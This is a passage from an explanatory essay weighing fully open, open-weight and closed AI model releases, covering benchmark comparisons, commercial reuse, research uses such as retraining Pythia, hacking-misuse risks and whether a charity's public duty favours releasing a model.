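None of this shows that publishing the data makes a model worse. Beam 1.0, which was not fully released, has the same score as K2 Horizon, and both use 23 billion parameters at a time. Ai2 compared Olmicro with 37 other open models on its own set of tests. The largest Olmicro scored 56.5 after training on less than half as much text as the slightly larger SmolLM3, which scored 56.7. Among the models whose training compute Ai2 could estimate, only Falcon-H1 did better with a similar amount.

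Openness mostly disadvantages a lab indirectly. A developer that promises to publish its data can't train on customers' conversations or on archives licensed for private use. K2 Horizon's developers replaced some of that data with about 10 trillion tokens of machine-written text, which they could publish. A fully open lab also can't charge much for a model that anyone can run, so it has less money for the next one. The gap between 18 and 46 is probably due more to money, staff and methods than to the release itself, since a lab could train a model in secret and publish everything when it finished.

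Far more people use open-weight models than fully open ones. Ollama, whose software runs downloaded models, claims 8.9 million developers as users in *all aboard open models* (2026). It names five model families as the most powerful on its cloud service, and none is fully open, though Nvidia's Nemotron comes close. Closed products reach far more people still, as ChatGPT's billions of prompts a day indicate.

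### Companies that use the work without paying

Ollama raised $88 million in 2026 to help people run models that other organisations had built. Its investors may make a lot of money from work that other people paid for, and such a company has no obligation to share the proceeds with the models' developers.

Letting companies profit from a charity's free model is less unfair than it sounds, because others can still use the model. If a start-up uses it to build a cheaper translation service, the start-up's customers gain too. A charity could reserve its models for non-commercial use, but that would exclude many of the small businesses and hospitals it wants to help.

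A better objection to open release is that the companies with the most chips gain the most. A teacher can download the same 375-billion-parameter model as a cloud company but can't run it on a laptop. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that a model needs computing power, further training and oversight to be useful, and that few organisations can supply them. They argue for public infrastructure alongside open release.

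The benefit to science is harder to measure, but some research would be impossible without full release. When EleutherAI introduced Pythia in 2023, its researchers went back to a late checkpoint, changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the remaining training data, and retrained the model from there. The model's gender bias fell, and its general language ability hardly changed. With only the finished weights, they could have measured the bias but not tested whether that data had caused it.

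Ai2 gives more recent examples. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used Olmo to check whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. Another group searched Olmo 3's training text to study how models reason about drug names. A hospital that uses a chatbot needs to know whether the chatbot recognises a drug or guesses from the sound of its name.

Ai2 says a fully open model was "essential" in all its examples, which is probably too strong. Researchers can measure bias in medical answers through hosted access, and need the data only to find out where the bias came from. The findings also may not hold for the larger models that most people use.

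Even so, full release gives scientists something they can't get elsewhere, while it mostly saves companies money on something they could buy or build. A research charity can therefore tolerate free use by companies.

### Open weights and hacking

Misuse is a more serious reason to hold back, and it has become more pressing as models have got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at this, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. If a similar gap held for Mythos, which Anthropic withheld in April, anyone could download a comparable model by about the end of the year.

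Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it. A developer that hosts its model can limit who uses it. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and that in testing the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Limiting access lets defenders fix such flaws before attackers have an equally good model.

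Supporters of open release think secrecy mostly handicaps the defenders. Ali Farhadi made this argument while he ran Ai2, asking in Axios' *Allen Institute CEO* (2024) whether it would be better for a handful of people or millions of experts to be able to fix a threat. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies have also warned Washington against "premature restrictions" on open weights. Several of them sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on, so they have a stake in the answer.

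Farhadi's argument works well for flaws that are hard to find but quick to fix everywhere, and less well when the fix takes time to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Those users needed the update sooner, and more experts would not have helped them.

Landay adds that closed models are also dangerous because intruders can steal them, outsiders may not notice when they fail, and a few companies decide who gets access. Governments can also cut off that access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to force Anthropic to take two of its models offline. Scientists studying those models would have had to stop, a risk they could have avoided by using a model whose weights they had downloaded.

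Developers can also leave some dangerous abilities out of an open model. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute removed text relevant to biological weapons before training, and the resulting models resisted a good deal of later training meant to put the knowledge back. The models could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. The method is less promising for hacking, because hacking skills are so close to those of ordinary programming.

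### Whether a duty to the public favours release

Charity law mostly lets a lab's directors decide how much to release. They should ask what a release would add to what anyone can already download. A criminal with access to Kimi K3.1 Pro has little reason to use Olmo 3, so Ai2 would protect almost nobody by withholding it, and researchers would lose access to its data. For Ai2 and EleutherAI at their present size, the duty to the public clearly favours full release.

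The answer would change if a non-profit trained the open model most capable of hacking. It could then publish the data, code and smaller versions immediately, give the largest model to people who maintain widely used software, and release its weights only when similar ones were available. The delay would harm science relatively little, because many studies of how models learn work best on small models.

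OpenAI is much closer to this second case. Its non-profit can easily defend keeping the weights of its strongest models private, but it would find it harder to justify, on the public's behalf, how little the company discloses about its training data, most of which would not help a hacker.

A lab's own interests can bias its judgement towards releasing too little or too much. OpenAI earns money from models that others can't copy, while Ai2 attracts grants and staff by publishing. Ai2's federal award commits it to fully open models, so if its directors wanted to withhold one for safety, they might first have to renegotiate with the funders of their largest cluster. Ai2 could avoid a rushed renegotiation by agreeing with them in advance that an outside body, such as the AI Security Institute, would test its most capable models before release, and that a bad result would justify a delay.
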